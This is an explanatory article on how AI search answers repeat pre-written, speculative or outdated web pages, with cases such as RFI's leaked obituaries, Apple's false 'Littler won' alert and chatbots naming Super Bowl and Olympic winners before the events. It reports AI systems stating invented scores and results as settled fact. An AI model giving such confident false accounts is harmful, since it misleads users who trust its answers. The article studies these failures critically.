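# Speculative, pre-written and outdated web pages as a source of error in AI answers built on search

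## How an AI answer is built from web pages, and which pages mislead it

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a fixed collection of text that doesn't cover anything that happens after its makers close it. To answer questions about recent events, AI assistants therefore search the web first and write from the results. A retrieval-grounded answer is one that a language model writes from documents fetched at the time of the question. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or grounding. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, rely on it, as do the search functions of the main chat assistants.

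An AI answer built on search links to its sources so that a reader can check it, but its accuracy depends on those sources. Some pages are speculative or were written before the events they describe, and others were once accurate but are now outdated. A model can repeat claims from either kind as settled fact, and a reader who follows the link will find the same words on the page.

### From page to answer

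Suppose that two invented towns, Harwick and Estmere, meet in a cup final, and someone asks an AI assistant who won. The process of answering starts well before the question, with a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Google says its crawlers find the vast majority of pages in its results without anyone submitting them. The crawlers add pages to an index, which Google says holds hundreds of billions of them. A site owner can instruct crawlers to keep out, but nobody puts that instruction on a page published by mistake, and a crawler has few other ways to detect whether the publisher meant the page to be read. The stored copy can also become outdated. If an editor changes a page on Tuesday, the index keeps Monday's text until the crawler returns. OpenAI's search tool fetches live pages by default, though developers can restrict it to cached and indexed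 ones.

During indexing, the search engine analyses each page's text and title, groups pages with similar content and picks one from each group to show. web.dev's *How search works*, an introduction for web developers, gives the example of an apple-pie recipe that appears at two addresses, where the engine keeps only one. Either copy of the recipe will do, but a news story and its corrected version may differ by a single sentence, and if the engine groups them, it may show the uncorrected one. Google says it picks the page that is most representative of the group, which is not necessarily the latest.

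A web page's code marks out the headline, the section headings, the side boxes and sometimes a machine-readable date. Much of this can disappear when software reduces the page to plain text, a loss that *HtmlRAG* (2024) takes as its starting point. The extraction program in *AICC* (2025), built to prepare training data rather than live search results, deletes every block tagged as a header or an aside, on the grounds that these rarely contribute to the main content. Even a reasonable rule like this can remove the headline, the date and a label such as "Opinion" or "Predictions", because many news sites put them in the header.

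Retrieval systems then cut long pages into passages, or chunks. The simplest method takes a fixed number of words at a time, which "severs content mid-thought", according to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic illustrates the problem with a sentence from a financial filing: "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." Once the sentence is cut from the filing, a reader can't tell which company or quarter it refers to.

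Engineers can repair this by putting the document's title and headings back at the front of every passage, as *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026) does. But some repairs help the system find a passage without helping the model interpret it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds the title to each paragraph for ranking and deliberately leaves the text given to the answering model unchanged. Even with the title, a passage may not show when the page was written.

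When a user asks a question, the model rarely searches for it as typed. Google's guide for website owners describes "query fan-out", in which the model writes several related searches at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. For questions about events, the model has to turn words such as "latest" or "this year" into search terms, based on what it takes today's date to be. If it has the wrong year, it searches for the wrong event, such as an earlier year's final. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists an incorrect temporal qualifier among the failures that occur before the search returns any pages.

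HyDE, a technique for writing search queries, can lead a search to pages written ahead of time. As Tang and colleagues describe it, a model writes a hypothetical answer and searches with that, because a document tends to look more like an answer than like a question. For the cup final, the hypothetical answer might be "Harwick won the final 2–1". The closest matches will be texts worded like that, whether or not the final has been played.

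Ranking decides which passages go forward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, a test environment for AI search, rank every passage separately on its own words and on its page's title, description, headings and machine-readable markup. They then combine the ranks:

score(q, p) = Σ 1 / (κ + rank(q, u))

Here q is the question, p is the passage, and u runs over the passage and each of those fields. The rank is u's position among the texts it is ranked against, and κ is a constant that reduces the advantage of the top ranks. With κ set at 60, a passage that ranks first on its title and third on its own words gets 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, from those two rankings. The sum does not depend on whether the event has happened. A second model, the reranker, then scores each of the best candidates separately for relevance to the question, so a contradiction between two passages does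 not affect either score.

Commercial engines use many more signals, hundreds according to Google, which also says its grounding retrieves up-to-date pages. Preferring fresh pages should help against old ones, but not against a match report published two days early, which will be among the freshest pages on the subject.

Some systems trim the passages again before the answering model receives them, keeping only the sentences that seem useful or compressing the text into a summary. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, describes a version in which Claude writes code to filter the results first. This reduces cost, but it could easily remove a line such as "we simulated the match on a computer", because that line does not help to answer who won.

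The information a model receives about each page varies. The prompt in *RAG-Stress* (2026) supplies only numbered passages, and its strict setting tells the model to treat them as the primary source of truth and answer from them "even if the documents appear mistaken". The prompt in *VeriCite* (2025) adds each page's title but no date. Claude's search tool returns the address, the title, the content and a field for the page's age, which Anthropic defines as the time the site was last updated. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a Wikipedia biography of Claude Shannon, a mathematician who died in 2001, is dated April 30, 2025. That date can be correct for an edit, but it doesn't show when a particular sentence in the article was first written.

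A model that controls its own search can read beyond the passages it first receives. OpenAI's tool, for example, lets reasoning models open a page or search within it. Opening the page can recover the headline and the date, but the model may miss both if it only searches the page for "won the final".

Citation is the last step, and it often gives the reader less information than the model had. Google's developer documentation for its grounding service uses the example question of who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. The answer, that Spain beat England 2–1, has citations that give a web address and a site name such as "uefa.com", but no date or headline. Anthropic's citations include the title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI's inline links cover only the most relevant references, and a developer has to request the full list of pages consulted. A reader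 who follows a link sees the whole page, including its labels, unless the publisher has since changed or removed it.

### Pre-written, speculative and stale pages

A pre-written page is written before an event as if it had already happened, to be published when it does. For example, on the Friday before a final, a reporter in Harwick might write "Harwick won the final on Sunday night in front of a full stadium", leave a gap for the score, and prepare a second version in which Estmere wins. Newsrooms work this way to save time. Either version can mislead an AI answer if the publishing system puts it at a public address before Sunday.

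A speculative page forecasts, imagines or argues for something that has not happened or that nobody has established. For example, a fan might simulate a final in a video game and post "Harwick won the final after extra time" under the heading "Our simulation". Visitors to the site know the result is simulated, but the sentence reads like news when it is extracted without the heading.

A stale page was correct when its author wrote it but is no longer correct when someone asks the question. For example, Harwick won the previous year's final, and a month after Estmere beat them, Harwick's website still calls the team the cup holders because someone forgot to update it.

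A speculative, pre-written or outdated page can act as a distractor, a retrieved document that supports a wrong answer to the question asked. Whether it does depends on the question, so the club's page is good evidence for someone who wants to know who held the cup last winter.

### Four dates

Hu and colleagues define the problem formally. A question q has a temporal constraint τ, such as "the latest"; each retrieved document d has a timestamp t(d); and the model must choose evidence that fits τ. However, this notation uses a single timestamp to represent several dates that can differ.

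The publication date is the day a page first appeared, not the day someone edited or republished it or a crawler fetched it. The event date is the day the thing described happened or is due to happen. The validity boundary is the date a statement stopped applying. The assumed current date is the date the answering system treats as today.

Suppose Harwick won the final on 15 June 2025 and Estmere won the next one on 14 June 2026. A page contains the sentence "Harwick won the final", and a user asks who won the most recent final.

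| Publication date | Event date | Validity boundary | Day of the question | Assumed current date | "Harwick won the final" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2025 | 15 June 2025 | 14 June 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2025 | True |
| 15 June 2025 | 15 June 2025 | 14 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | False: Estmere won the latest final |
| 15 June 2025 | 15 June 2025 | 14 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 1 September 2025 | False, though it fits the system's date |
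| 12 June 2026 | 14 June 2026 | None: it never applied | 13 June 2026 | 13 June 2026 | False: nobody has played the match |

The error in the last row is in one way the easiest to catch. The page was published before the event it describes in the past tense, so a system that had both dates could find the error by comparing them. This comparison does not work for the stale report in the second row, because its publication date and event date agree. The page does not include its validity boundary, because the writer in 2025 could not have known who would win in 2026. The boundary comes from another page, the report of Estmere's win. This is supersession, the replacement of one statement by a later one on the same matter. A system has to find the later statement before it can discount the earlier one.

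"Harwick won the final" can stop being true only because "the final" refers to the latest one. Adding the year, as in "Harwick won the 2025 final", would keep it true. News writers leave the year out because their readers know it.

Republication can also make an outdated claim look current. Hu and colleagues give the example of a claim about who holds the record for an award, which was true until February 2024 and which an unreliable site republishes in 2026. The new timestamp makes the page one of the newest documents on the subject, so a rule that prefers the newest page would choose it.

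### What a text claims to be

Dates help less with the fan's simulation, because it has no real event date and a site could post a game like it before or after the match. It can be recognized by its epistemic status, which is what a text claims to be (report, forecast, draft, hypothesis or correction) and how firmly it asserts its content. Writers signal this status with words in the sentence, such as "may" or "is expected to", and with a heading, a section name or a note at the top. Extraction and chunking tend to strip away headings, section names and notes, while words in the sentence stay with the passage. A pre-written report has few such words because it is meant to read like the finished article.

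*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) draws a related distinction between factual questions, where evidence reduces the uncertainty and a system should use it to settle on an answer, and questions of opinion, where the disagreement is real and the system should preserve it. A forecast belongs with questions of opinion until the event and with factual questions afterwards. If two pundits back different teams before a final, both predictions are worth reporting. Once the final has been played, one match report outweighs them both, even though the text of the predictions hasn't changed.

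### Invention, planted falsehoods and satire

Models also make things up, which is a different failure. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) defines fabricated content as unverifiable information that is not grounded in any retrieved passage. A model that answers "Harwick" from the reporter's draft has not fabricated anything, because the draft contains those words. The paper also has a category for misinterpretation, where the model misrepresents what it retrieved. Mistaking a draft for a report could fit there, but it is hard to call that a misreading if nothing in the passage marked it as a draft. A check that compares the answer with its source would not catch the error, because the two match.

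Distrusting unknown or unreliable sites offers some protection against pages written to deceive. It offers much less against speculative, pre-written and outdated pages, which may be honest work published by a reputable newspaper. Satire is a closer comparison, because satirists don't mean to deceive either. Google's May 2024 account of its early AI Overview errors attributed some of them to satire and forum jokes rather than to invention by the model, which is evidence that the type of page matters. But a satirical claim is false by design, whereas a news report drafted before an event might have turned out to be true.

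*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al., 2025) introduced a scheme for classifying disagreements between sources, in which only one of the three kinds of page has its own category. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) lists the five categories as no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. The stale page is outdated information. The draft and the simulation would probably count as misinformation, along with deliberate lies, because that category covers any factual question on which some sources are wrong. Both categories require a second source that disagrees. On the Saturday before the final, the draft may be the only page that names a winner, and the scheme would then record no conflict.

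## The obituaries of living people that Radio France Internationale published in 2020

On 16 November 2020, Radio France Internationale (RFI), a French public radio station, published obituaries of about a hundred people who were still alive. They included Queen Elizabeth II, the footballer Pelé, the actors Clint Eastwood and Brigitte Bardot, the former US president Jimmy Carter and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. RFI's journalists had written them in advance, and copies soon appeared on Google, Yahoo and MSN. Today's AI assistants did not exist yet, but the drafts spread through the kind of automatic copying and indexing that now supplies those assistants with pages.

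### Why newsrooms write obituaries early

An obituary is mostly biography and career highlights, which a reporter can write long before the death. Only the time and manner of death have to be added later, according to Snopes' *Premature CNN Obituaries* (2003), and a newsroom with a draft ready is less likely to publish after its rivals. The Star Tribune reported that The New York Times has more than 1,500 such obituaries ready. French journalists sometimes call them *viandes froides*, or cold cuts, according to HuffPost.

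Some of RFI's drafts were more complete than others. In one, Khamenei "died on XXXXX at the age of XXXXXXX". There seem to have been two drafts for the Queen. One, which JOE quotes from the Guardian, left the cause of death blank. In the other, which a reader captured in a screenshot, she had caught the coronavirus and "did not survive the pulmonary complications brought on by the disease".

HuffPost links that invented cause of death to the rise in British cases in the autumn of 2020. But the obituary gives the Queen's age as 93, and she had turned 94 on 21 April. If the age was right when the reporter wrote it, the draft dates from the first months of the pandemic, and the guess about the virus had been in RFI's system for more than half a year.

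### From RFI's system to Google, Yahoo and MSN

The drafts appeared while RFI was moving its website to a new content management system, according to the station's statement in the BBC's *Radio France Internationale publishes obituaries of people still alive*. This kind of software stores each article with its headline, its section and usually a status such as "draft" or "published". RFI called the cause a "technical problem" and a "major bug" but didn't explain the fault in detail. Such a move involves copying a large archive and converting every field, so the new system may have ignored or misread the old drafts' status.

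The Star Tribune reported that Google and Yahoo News automatically picked up some of the drafts, while RFI said in its statement that the drafts went out to partner sites. These may be two descriptions of the same process, because publishers commonly supply partners with a feed, a machine-readable list of new articles that the partner's software checks and copies. With such a feed, Yahoo could publish Pelé's obituary without anyone there checking whether he had died. A system that answers questions from the web could then find the same error on several sites, some of them better known to users than RFI's.

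Accounts differ on how quickly RFI removed the obituaries. HuffPost reported that RFI deleted them quickly but that they still appeared in Google's results several hours later. The Star Tribune reported that RFI apologised and started taking them down only several hours after they first ran. If the Star Tribune is right, the obituaries stayed in Google's results partly because RFI had not yet removed them. Neither account includes the time the last copy disappeared.

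Some of the people wrongly reported dead took the mistake well. Abdoulaye Wade, a former president of Senegal, then 94, posted a photograph of himself relaxing in a lawn chair.

### CNN's open server and CBS's "DO NOT PUBLISH" page

Drafts can also become public without anyone publishing them. In April 2003, CNN's designers had mock-up obituary pages for Ronald Reagan, Dick Cheney, Fidel Castro, Nelson Mandela and others on an internal development site. The Southeast Missourian (2003) reported that the site had lost its password protection, which CNN blamed on human error, so anyone with the address could open the pages.

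CNN's main news site did not lead directly to the development site, but users of Fark, a website for sharing odd news, found the mock-ups, and Google had already indexed them, according to The Smoking Gun's *CNN's Premature Obituaries*. CNN took the pages down about 20 minutes after their exposure, according to the same article. Those 20 minutes probably started when people noticed the pages, because CNN's technicians were still trying to work out the next day how long the server had been open.

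RFI's draft obituaries went out through the station's normal channels, with the same kind of web address and place in the feed as a real article. A crawler found CNN's mock-ups even though they had neither.

On 15 April 2018, the family of Barbara Bush, the 92-year-old former first lady, announced that she would seek comfort care instead of further treatment. That afternoon CBS News briefly published her obituary. The headline began and ended with the words "DO NOT PUBLISH", according to the Star-Telegram's *CBS erroneously publishes obituary for former first lady Barbara Bush* (2018). The timing suggests that someone was preparing the page in the live publishing system, where a wrong click could release it, but this is a guess. When iMediaEthics published *Barbara Bush not dead, CBS accidentally reported she was?*, CBS had not replied to its questions about how the page had gone live and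 for how long.

The warning was addressed to colleagues, but publishing software would treat it as part of the headline. The opening paragraph below it looked finished, with her correct age, a plausible medical history and an invented statement from a family spokesman that she "passed away peacefully in her home, surrounded by loved ones". If an extraction program had dropped the headline, nothing in the wording of the remaining text would have distinguished it from a real report.

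The error can also be in the headline rather than the text. In 1998 a coding error put the Associated Press's advance obituary of the comedian Bob Hope on the agency's website. The claim that Hope had died appeared only in the headline, and a congressman announced his death on the floor of the House of Representatives.

### The wrong verdict on Amanda Knox

Mail Online, the website of the British newspaper the Daily Mail, made a different kind of mistake on 3 October 2011, when the publishing system worked as intended but a person chose the wrong draft. An Italian court was ruling on the appeal of Amanda Knox, an American convicted of murdering Meredith Kercher, and the Mail had an article ready for each outcome. The judge first found Knox guilty of slander and then cleared her of murder. In the confusion, the Mail published the article for a guilty verdict.

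This draft also described what happened after the verdict. It said that Knox "sank into her chair sobbing uncontrollably", that the Kercher family stared straight ahead, and that guards took Knox to a waiting van. It also reported prosecutors declaring that justice had been done. Tabloid Watch's *PCC upholds complaint about MailOnline's 'Knox guilty' article* (2011) reproduces the Mail's defence, which was that it had obtained the prosecutors' quotations before the verdict, for use if the appeal failed, and that the Italian authorities had told its reporter that everyone found guilty of murder goes on suicide watch. The defence, as quoted there, offered no comparable basis for the description of Knox sobbing.

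The Press Complaints Commission (PCC), the regulator that enforced the British press's code of practice, upheld the complaints in December 2011. It accepted what journalists call "set and hold" articles, because newspapers need to report quickly, but held that describing "reactions and behaviour that have not taken place, in a factual manner" always breached the code's accuracy clause. The Mail disciplined the person responsible and changed its rules so that held stories would contain only the basic verdict and factual background, without descriptive colour or quotations based on possible outcomes.

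The new rule makes a leaked draft less harmful because the draft contains less that could be false. It may also make the draft easier to doubt, since the draft lacks the eyewitness detail and named sources that careful readers look for in a trustworthy report and that models have presumably learned to associate with one.

Sources disagree about how long the article was online. InPublishing's *PCC upholds complaint against MailOnline* gives the PCC's figure of 90 seconds. Seattle Weekly (2011), whose writer had spotted the article, put it at about 30 minutes. A cached copy might explain some of the difference. A program that copies new articles as they appear could save one within 90 seconds.

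### Signs that a page was a draft

Human readers of the RFI obituaries quickly realised something was wrong. Software could have used many of the same clues, though each has weaknesses.

**Blanks and placeholders.** A program can easily search for "XXXXX" or an empty date of death, and this would have caught the Khamenei draft. But a placeholder shows only that a text is unfinished, not that its subject is alive. When Christopher Hitchens died in December 2011, the Washington Post published an obituary that still contained placeholder text, as iMediaEthics notes. Some placeholders also look like real information. CNN's page on Cheney had the dates "1941–2001", which a program would accept as a normal lifespan even though Cheney was the serving vice-president in 2003.

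**Editors' notes.** Some RFI headlines included remarks such as "LAST UPDATED in JULY 2019". An article about a death that week should not have been last updated sixteen months earlier, so the remark is strong evidence that the obituary was written in advance. A system can use this evidence only if it keeps the headline, and many do not.

Pre-written obituaries may contain facts that don't fit. The Queen's age was wrong by a year, which a system could check from her date of birth and the current date. Real news reports also get ages wrong, so this clue is useful mainly alongside others. Templates can also leave in details about someone else. *Reports of my death are greatly exaggerated* (Bettinelli, 2003) reported that the lower half of CNN's pages seemed to come from the obituary of Britain's Queen Mother, and that the Pope's contained the phrase "Queen Consort".

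The lack of any other report of the Queen's death on 16 November was probably the best evidence that she was alive, because every large news organisation would have reported it within minutes. To use this evidence, a system has to recognise that the copies on Yahoo and MSN came from RFI and were not separate reports. Bernard Tapie, a French businessman with cancer, is a harder case. Le Monde had published his obituary by mistake in 2019, and a sports channel had announced his death on screen earlier in 2020. A search for confirmation might have found those reports, which were independent of RFI.

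The false Knox verdict would have passed this kind of check for a while, because several outlets made the same error from the same courtroom. *Daily Mail criticised over Amanda Knox guilty story* says the Guardian reported a guilty verdict in its live blog and apologised about an hour later.

Anyone who looked at RFI's home page could also see that something had broken, because a hundred famous people do not die on the same day. A system answering a question about one person retrieves only that person's obituary, so it misses this evidence of the error.

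### What publishers can do, and why copies remain

The most reliable protection is access control, where the server refuses to send a page to anyone who has not logged in. A crawler then receives an error message and has no text to index. CNN relied on this until its password protection failed. Drafts can also be kept on a separate machine from the public site, so that a mistaken status or a wrong click cannot publish them.

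A weaker measure is "noindex", an instruction in a page's code or in the server's reply for search engines to leave the page out of their results. A publisher can have its software add the instruction to every draft automatically. It does not stop people from opening the page, and crawlers can ignore it. It can also fail if the site blocks crawlers from fetching the page, because they then never read the instruction, and a search engine may still list the address because other sites link to it. If RFI's new software treated the drafts as published articles, it would not have added the instruction.

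After a leak, the publisher can delete the page and ask search engines to drop it. Google lets site owners hide an address from its results for about six months, by which time its crawler should have found that the page is gone. The request covers only Google's search results, so RFI would have had to contact Yahoo and MSN separately about copies on their servers.

The Sun Journal reported that the day after CNN closed the server that had leaked its mock-up obituaries, Google still listed a page called "Ronald Reagan Remembered" and The Smoking Gun had its own copies of the mock-ups. Nobody could withdraw those copies, because The Smoking Gun had saved them on purpose. An AI company's own index or cache is another place where a deleted text can survive.

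Deletion also leaves nothing to contradict the copies. Mail Online replaced the wrong verdict with the correct one, so a crawler that returned to the site would find the correction. If it returned to RFI's deleted obituary of Clint Eastwood, it would find an error page, which is no evidence that he is alive. RFI would have served both readers and machines better by posting a short notice at the same address, stating that it had published a draft by mistake and that the subject was living.

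RFI's parent company, France Médias Monde, now has a written corrections policy, the *Charte de rectification* (2024). Under this policy, readers can see the date and time of a page's last update, and some corrections require additional information. This helps people who visit the original page, but a partner's copy may not receive the update, and a search engine may treat the update time as the publication date.

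### AI answers and the false report of Sam Altman's death

None of these accounts of the RFI, CNN, CBS and Mail Online cases mentions an AI answer that repeated a draft. All four cases happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the lack of reported AI errors is weak evidence about what an assistant would do with a similar leak today. The danger is inferred from how AI systems work and is so far undocumented.

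AI answers have announced false deaths after drawing on fabricated pages rather than leaked drafts. According to Onyx Digital's blog post *The correction runs on a different clock*, DuckDuckGo's AI answer tool told users in June 2026 that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The tool had combined a Reddit hoax, a fake local news site and a real report of an unrelated rabies death in Ohio.

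The best-known recent case, the false report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had died, came from a Wikipedia edit rather than a leaked draft or an AI-written answer. At 09:47 UTC on 12 August 2026, someone rewrote Altman's biography to claim that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day, and put the whole page into the past tense. A volunteer reversed the edit 42 minutes later, but Google's systems had already copied the date of death into Altman's Knowledge Panel, the box of facts beside or above the search results. A user posted a screenshot of the panel at 12:36, about two hours after the reversal, but may have taken it earlier. Google removed the date the same day, though nobody outside the company knows exactly when.

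Sources differ on which Google system displayed the false report of Sam Altman's death. The OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO*, an entry in a database of AI incidents whose summary is itself AI-generated, blames Google's "AI-powered search and knowledge panel". Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life*, refer to Google's "search overview", which is easy to confuse with AI Overviews. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* traces the date to the Knowledge Graph, an older database that Google fills automatically from public sources. No language model generated the claim from the biography. Onyx Digital looked for a language model that had repeated the claim after its removal from Wikipedia but did not establish that any had.

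The comparison with RFI is still useful because in both cases an automatic copy remained after its source was corrected. Unlike RFI's website, Wikipedia has a public history with the time of every edit. That history shows that the claim of Altman's death was new, that it came from a single edit and that a volunteer soon rejected it, but Google's panel showed the claim without this information.

The panel was also inconsistent, describing Altman as the current "CEO of OpenAI" next to a date of death. Onyx Digital proposes that search systems never show a death date beside a current job, and that they find at least one independent source before showing any death date. Either rule would probably have prevented the error, since no major outlet had reported a death, according to Android Authority's *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (2026).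 Applied to the RFI drafts, the rule about current jobs would have protected the Queen and Khamenei, who were both in office, but not Brigitte Bardot, who had given up acting decades before.

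## Winners announced before the contest: darts, the Super Bowl and Olympic skating

AI systems have also named the winners of contests that had not yet happened, even when no newsroom had leaked a draft. In the clearest case, the BBC could identify which of its own stories the software had used. In other cases, nobody has found a page containing the false result, and the model may have generated it without a source.

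### Luke Littler's semi-final

On the morning of 3 January 2025, a BBC employee's iPhone showed a notification that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a 17-year-old English darts player, had won his semi-final the night before, but the final against Michael van Gerwen did not start until 19:30 that day. Apple Intelligence, the AI software on recent iPhones, had written the message by condensing several alerts into one, and the result looked like a BBC News alert. *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, a BBC report, traced the false line to the BBC's story about the semi-final.

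The error arose when a model shortened an already short text. Nobody had asked a question and the software had not searched for anything, so this was not a retrieval-grounded answer, and search and ranking played no part. According to an early version of the BBC's report, preserved by News Sniffer, a website that records changes to news articles, Apple's software was summarising three much longer headlines. It summarised the other two correctly.

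The first sentence of the BBC's semi-final story, *Littler thrashes Bunting to set up Van Gerwen final*, contains nearly everything in the false line.

| BBC's opening sentence | Apple's summary |
|---|---|
| "Teenager Luke Littler" | "Luke Littler" |
| "thrashed Stephen Bunting 6-1" | "won" |
| "to set up a PDC World Championship final" | "PDC World Championship" |
| "against Michael van Gerwen on Friday" | Nothing |

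The comparison is approximate, because the software worked from the alert's headline, not this sentence. But it shows that a small change was enough to make the summary false. Littler did win a match in the PDC World Championship on Thursday. The summary attached that win to the whole tournament and dropped the words that showed the title was still undecided. "Luke Littler reaches PDC World Championship final" would have been correct and only one word longer.

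Another summary shown to BBC Sport app users that day correctly described Littler as facing Van Gerwen in the final, but it also included the incorrect claim that the "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the BBC thought the claim came from a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player.

Littler won the final 7–3 that evening, according to RNZ's *Luke 'The Nuke' Littler downs Van Gerwen 7-3 to become youngest champ* (2025). Anyone who reviewed the false alert on Saturday without checking when it appeared would have marked it correct. A test for premature results therefore has to record the time of each answer.

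### The "Netanyahu arrested" summary and Apple's response

Apple's software made a similar mistake on 21 November 2024, when it combined three New York Times alerts into a message that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The evidence is a little weaker than in Littler's case, because the BBC could not independently verify the screenshot posted by ProPublica journalist Ken Schwencke, and the New York Times declined to comment.

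One summary reported an arrest warrant as an arrest, and the other reported a semi-final win as a win in the final, though the arrest might never happen and the player might lose. Often only a word or two in a headline marks the difference, and a model shortening the text can easily cut them. The model was probably also small. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that he understood it had about three billion parameters and ran on the phone itself. He concluded that language models should not be used to summarise headlines without human review.

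The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024 after another summary falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple replied in January, promising an update "in the coming weeks", according to City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines*. The update was meant to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, but critics thought this change inadequate. Within days Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its next software release. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* also reported that summaries for other apps would appear in italics.

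News summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users now see a warning in red text when they first turn the summaries on, and a footer identifies them as Apple Intelligence's work. Apple said little about what else had changed. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week and could not recall any since the feature's return. This is one person's experience, but he also looked for public complaints about the new version and found none.

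### The Super Bowl scores of February 2024

The Kansas City Chiefs beat the San Francisco 49ers 25–22 in the Super Bowl on 11 February 2024. Before the game, someone asked a chatbot for the betting odds. It replied that the game had "already happened" on 10 February and that the 49ers had won 34–28. Hypertext, a South African technology site, attributes this answer to Google's Gemini, while NESN's *Chat GPT Claims To Know Winner Of Chiefs-49ers Super Bowl LVIII Matchup* (2024) attributes it to ChatGPT. The confusion may have arisen because the screenshot of the answer appeared on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT.

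Microsoft's Copilot also named the 49ers as winners, but with a score of 24–21, according to MSPoweruser's *Gemini revealed the score of the Super Bowl before the game*. Copilot added that quarterback Brock Purdy had "rallied" the team.

A web page could have supplied a score like these. Four days before the game, Fortune (2024) published the prediction record of Madden NFL, a video game whose makers simulate each Super Bowl in advance. For the previous year's game, the article lists a simulated score of Eagles 31, Chiefs 17 next to the actual score of Chiefs 38, Eagles 35. Like the fan's simulated cup final, such a score could reach a model without the label that marks it as simulated. But there is no evidence that either chatbot used this page, and neither Hypertext nor MSPoweruser identifies a page that gave the 49ers a 34–28 or 24–21 win.

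The details suggest that the models invented the results. Previews would have given the date of the game as 11 February, but the chatbot put it on the 10th. The two products would probably have given the same score if they had read the same false report. Gemini also claimed that the Chiefs' quarterback, Patrick Mahomes, ran for 286 yards. He ran for 66, according to the NFL's *National Football League Game Summary*. A quarterback could ordinarily pass for 286 yards, so the model may have mislabelled a typical passing total as rushing yards. MSPoweruser calls the accounts "entirely fictional", which is probably right, although only Google and Microsoft could check what their systems had retrieved.

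The chatbot that gave the 34–28 score correctly stated that the day was 11 February, so the error did not come from having the wrong date. The wording of the question cannot explain the answer either, since people ask for betting odds before a game.

### Ilia Malinin and the Olympic free skate

On 13 February 2026, the American figure skater Ilia Malinin led the men's event at the Milan-Cortina Winter Olympics by more than five points going into his free skate, the second and deciding part of the event. Betting odds at that point implied that he had a more than 99% chance of winning. He fell twice and finished eighth, and Mikhail Shaidorov of Kazakhstan won gold.

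Seer Interactive's *The Story AI Tells First Is the Story That Sticks* reported that Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search engine, had named Malinin champion before he skated. Seer is a marketing agency that sells services to companies concerned about how they appear in AI answers, and its report ends with advice for them, so Seer has a commercial interest in showing that these answers can go badly wrong.

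The agency used a bulk-prompting tool called Scrunch to send identical prompts to seven AI products from 6 to 14 February. It collected 8,943 responses to 784 different prompts. Of these, 3,850 responses to 365 prompts were about Malinin, and the rest were about Lindsey Vonn, an American skier who crashed in the Olympic downhill. On the day of the free skate, one question was "Who won men's figure skating gold at Milan-Cortina 2026?" The agency summarised the answers as follows.

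| Product | Morning of 13 February, before the free skate | 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Result pending | Malinin finished eighth |
| Google AI Mode | Result pending | Malinin finished eighth |
| Google AI Overviews | Team event only | Malinin finished eighth |
| Gemini | Malinin won gold | Event had not yet occurred |
| Perplexity | Malinin won gold | No data |
| Meta AI | Invented score | No current information |
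| Claude | No current information | No current information |

Gemini and Perplexity both cited real reports about the team event, in which Malinin and his American teammates had won gold on 8 February. Perplexity stated that he had "secured the victory in the men's free skate on February 8". Malinin did perform a free skate and win gold that day, but in the team event. As in the Littler summary, the model combined true details into a false result. The link between the error and a source is less certain here because the agency describes the citations without listing the pages.

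Meta AI may have been a third product that reported a result early. The agency's table dates Meta AI's invented score to the morning of the free skate, but the agency's text counts only two false announcements. Meta AI gave Malinin 194.63 points for the free skate and 310.67 in total. His real score in the short program, the first part of the event, was 108.16, so the two scores added up to only 302.79. This error could have been found before anyone knew the result.

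The report does not say how many responses named Malinin as champion. It quotes one from each product, so readers cannot tell whether the error was common or happened once. The agency recorded when it collected each response, but not the exact time of the query. The timing matters less here than for Littler, because Malinin never won the title, so the answer would have been false at any time. Nobody outside the agency appears to have reported the two answers.

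The agency argues that strong agreement among forecasters can lead a model to report the expected result. It compares Malinin's case with Vonn's crash, after which the products updated faster. But two athletes are too few to establish this, and Malinin had also just won gold in another event, which could explain the error without any effect from the forecasts. A better test would include an equally strong favourite who had not just won something else.

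The agency's broader claim, that AI products stick to their first answer, relies heavily on Claude and Meta AI, which never updated their answers. Both seem to have answered without current information, so their consistency is weak evidence of how a model treats new pages. Gemini's answers also fit the claim poorly, since they went from naming a champion on the 13th to stating on the 14th that the event had not happened.

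### Other early results, from football to a games console

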